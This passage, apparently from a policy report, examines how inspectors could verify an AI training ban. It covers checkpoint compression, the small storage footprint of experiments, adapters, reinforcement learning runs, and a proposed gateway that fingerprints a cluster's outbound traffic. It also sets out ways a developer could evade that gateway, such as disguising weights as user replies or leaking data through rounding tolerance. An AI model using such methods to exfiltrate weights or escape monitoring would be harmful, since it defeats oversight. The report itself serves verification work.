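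The best ratio is also hard to reach. Peng and colleagues got a ratio close to 16 only at one training step after the base checkpoint, and at least 8 over the next ten steps. The example run would take about 37 steps between checkpoints if it saved every 9.3 minutes. The developer would also have to keep the base checkpoint, because the later files are useless without it.

Peng and colleagues cite a more aggressive method with a claimed reduction of up to 70 times, which would shrink 14 TB to 200 GB. But they warn that the model's error jumps when training resumes from such a file and can take hundreds or thousands of steps to recover. In the example run, 1,000 steps take about four hours. At 7.8 failures a day, recoveries of that length would take more than 24 hours for each day of training, so the run could use these files only as a last resort. BitSnap had a milder effect, which its developers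 put at about 4.5% in a test on a small model. They tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

### What a compressed file shows

A developer that only wants to run a model can also store its weights at lower precision. *Beyond Release* (2025) reports that loading Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB of memory with 16-bit weights and 405 GB with 8-bit weights. Lowering the precision discards information that lossless compression would keep, but the model usually still works well.

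The table shows what an inspector would conclude about the example model from size alone, assuming 14 bytes per parameter for a full checkpoint and 2 for anything else.

| What the developer keeps | Size | Parameters the inspector would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 1 trillion |
| Full checkpoint at BitSnap's best ratios | 6.1 TB | 438 billion |
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 1 trillion |
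| 16-bit weights at ZipNN's rate | 1.3 TB | 654 billion |
| 8-bit weights | 1 TB | 500 billion |
| 4-bit weights | 0.5 TB | 250 billion |
| Changed weights only, at BitSnap's best ratio | 0.125 TB | 63 billion |

These errors all make the model look smaller than it is. A very large file is therefore still a good reason to ask questions, but a small file does little to rule out a large model. Inspectors can correct most of the errors by unpacking the file and reading the matrix shapes, but if the file stores only differences from a base checkpoint, they would also need that checkpoint to reconstruct the model. Compression also makes deleted data harder to recognise, because it removes most of the statistical pattern that would identify a recovered fragment as part of a model.

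Compression would also make the storage balance less reliable. If the example developer held 20 PB of models and began compressing them by 49.5%, it would free 9.9 PB, nearly 12 times the volume of the hidden run's daily checkpoints. Inspectors would need to compare uncompressed sizes, or at least know when the developer changed its compression settings.

### How much a small experiment leaves behind

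A ban on restricted research would cover experiments as well as finished models, and many experiments are small. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. For each innovation, he estimated the total computation used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would limiting them to the computation used to train GPT-2, roughly 10²¹ operations.

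Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. Whether inspectors could find the files from such an experiment depends on the size of the model. A common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with *N* parameters then takes 6 × *N* × 20*N* operations, or 120*N*². For 10²¹ operations:

*N* = √(10²¹ ÷ 120) ≈ 2.9 billion parameters

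The full checkpoint would be about 40 GB. If researchers ran a thousand such experiments and kept one full checkpoint from each, the checkpoints would take up 40 TB. That is 0.017% of the example developer's storage and would fit on one 44 TB hard drive. The individual files would often be smaller, because Barnett adds up the operations for all the models in a paper. If ten equal models shared the 10²¹ operations, each would have a 13 GB checkpoint.

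| Operations | Parameters | Full checkpoint | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.9 billion | 13 GB | 69 |
| 10²¹ | 2.9 billion | 40 GB | 694 |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 404 GB | 69,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 289 billion | 4 TB | 6.9 million |

The last column assumes the same speed per accelerator as the example run. A hundredfold increase in computation makes the checkpoint only ten times larger, so evidence from chips grows much faster than evidence from storage as research scales up. Checkpoints also shrink more slowly than computation as experiments get smaller. A 10²¹-operation experiment uses 1/33,000 of the example run's computation, but its checkpoint is about 1/350 of the size. This does little to help detect the experiment at a large AI company, where a 40 GB file is ordinary.

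Even inspectors who found the file might not learn what the experiment tested. Barnett marks 13 of the 36 innovations as faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so a model trained with them would look the same as one trained without them. He counts the computation needed for nine as negligible, and researchers could test these without training a whole model. He classes only eight as changes to a model's architecture, the kind most likely to show up in a checkpoint's header. For the rest, inspectors would learn more from code and research notes.

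### Whether important ideas need larger tests

Researchers disagree about how much small experiments can reveal. Scher cites people in the industry who report that many ideas work well in small tests but scale poorly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes an idea that did poorly in small tests but worked well at scale. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, showed little benefit when researchers introduced it in 2019, because they tested it mainly on small models. It became important as models grew, so a team limited to small experiments might have dropped it.

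*Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises experiments that suggest two innovations improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. They are the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text. Together they accounted for 91% of the efficiency gains when the researchers projected their results to a run of 2 × 10²³ operations.

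But an idea that works at scale may still come from a small experiment. Barnett estimates that the original Transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. The Chinchilla work took about 10²³ operations. Inspectors searching storage would have had almost no chance of finding the Transformer work and a somewhat better chance of finding the Chinchilla work. A violator could probably collect promising ideas without leaving much evidence, but would run a larger risk of detection when it tried to confirm them.

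Barnett's estimates also leave out failed experiments, later tests at scale and unpublished work inside companies. Among innovations that used significant computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median in 2028 would be 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a single model with a 1.3 TB checkpoint. But he notes that researchers under a cap would have reason to run smaller experiments and stop them sooner.

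Better algorithms can sometimes make storage more informative than chip use. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, one eleventh of the 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, though some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with more parameters, so its full checkpoint would be about 65% larger than Llama's.

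### Adapters and reinforcement learning

A developer can also improve an existing model without saving another full-sized copy. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger model. The best-known kind, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. Multiplied together, they give a correction to the large matrix. The benchmark's 405B model has matrices of 16,384 by 53,248, or 872 million numbers. A typical adapter for one of these might use a 16,384 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 53,248 matrix:

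16 × (16,384 + 53,248) ≈ 1.1 million numbers

Adapters of this size for all the matrices in the model's 126 layers would need 0.62 billion numbers. A full checkpoint of these adapters would be about 9 GB, compared with 5.7 TB for a full checkpoint of the model. Many adapters are smaller. In the sample that Wang and colleagues used, adapters made up 22% of the models but only 0.09% of the data, and they averaged about 52 MB each.

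Adapter files are too small for any storage balance to detect. A search might find them, because an adapter's settings usually include the name of the model it modifies. How much this matters depends on what the agreement restricts. A limit on large training runs would probably not cover adapters, because training them takes little compute, but a ban on teaching models certain dangerous skills would have to.

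Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because it can use a lot of computation. Much of that computation goes into producing the model's attempts at a task, so the weights may change only once every few minutes. Suppose the example run's 16,000 accelerators spent 60 days on this, starting from a declared model and taking ten minutes per step. The step counter would reach 8,640, compared with 346,000 for the original run. An inspector who expected ordinary training would think the new run had been short. A lineage test would not correct that impression, because the new model would descend from the declared one.

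Barnett notes that training after the first stage has generally used much less computation, but that this may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Records of the model's attempts at tasks may be better evidence of reinforcement learning than checkpoints. Unlike customers' conversations, which cover many subjects, these records contain many attempts at the same task, usually with a score for each. The developer could delete them after use, though researchers often want to study them.

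### Copies outside the building

Once a run is over, the developer no longer needs the optimizer state or the 16,000 accelerators. It can send the 2 TB of final weights elsewhere and delete the original. A link of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

With 8-bit weights, the transfer would take about 13 minutes. A full checkpoint would take about three hours, so the developer could also move one if it wanted to continue training later.

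Honest developers keep copies in other places too, as backups or to serve users in several regions. An agreement could require developers to list every location where they store large models. A copy at an unlisted location would then be a breach even if nobody could prove why it was there. Inspectors would still have to find the location, and might have no right to enter it if it was in a country outside the agreement.

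The copy would also be usable without a large data centre. *Beyond Release* says that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 11 H100s with 16-bit weights, mainly because each chip has only 80 GB of memory. By the same arithmetic, the example model would need 25, or 13 with 8-bit weights, plus more for its working memory. A model that took 16,000 accelerators to train could therefore run on a few servers in an ordinary office building, a site far too small for satellites to pick out. Those servers could handle only a limited number of users, so a developer that wanted millions would probably have to return to a monitored site.

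### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Inspectors could instead try to detect the weights as they leave the site. If the site only trains models, this might be as simple as counting the data going out and asking about any transfer large enough to be a model. If it also serves users, ordinary traffic could hide the transfer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could send out 40 GB of replies per second in the extreme case where every token travels in its own 200-byte package. At that rate, a 2 TB transfer would equal 50 seconds of replies.

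They propose a gateway device that would work like this:

1. The device sits between the cluster and the outside world, at a point where the data centre has already removed the encryption that protects traffic on the internet.
2. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one.
3. It hashes the contents and passes only the hashes to inspectors. The developer keeps the contents.
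4. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes. The developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it gives the same result.

Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Splitters in the optical fibre would give each side a copy of the relevant signals, so the developer could confirm that only hashes reached the inspectors.

If a developer disguised the hidden model's weights as replies to users, the declared model would fail to reproduce those replies, but inspectors would find this out only if they tested some of them. At 40 GB per second, the 2 TB would make up 0.06% of one day's traffic, so inspectors would need about 4,000 random checks of that day to have a 90% chance of finding part of it. If they did not know the day and had to sample a whole year, they would need about 1.5 million checks.

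The developer would also have to store the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues put a year of traffic at 1,260 PB, more than five times the example developer's total storage. They estimate that the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and that more efficient packaging could reduce the volume by orders of magnitude.

Some data could still leak through the replies. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can make the same model answer the same question slightly differently, so the test has to tolerate small mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a developer could use this tolerance to send out 40 megabits per second from a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs. At that rate, sending the example model's weights would take four to five days. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek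 released some in 2026. Nobody has yet built and tested the whole gateway.

The device would detect only the export of the hidden run's results, not the run itself. It works only if the monitored links are the only way out, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical security of the site to others. It would not reveal a copy that left before the device was installed or one that was carried out on a drive. It also does not limit hidden messages coming in, because users can send almost anything.

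Research findings would be especially hard to contain. Cankaya and colleagues accept that no device can block every very short message, and they see hidden work with short results as the main remaining risk. A model is far too large to send this way, but a thousand small experiments might show that one optimizer needs half as much data as another, and a researcher could remember that result.

For large models, the gateway could make searching the disks more worthwhile. If the weights could not leave through the network, they would have to stay on site or be carried out, so inspectors could concentrate on the disks and the doors. Door checks would have to be thorough, because a 2 TB solid-state drive can be the size of a stick of gum.
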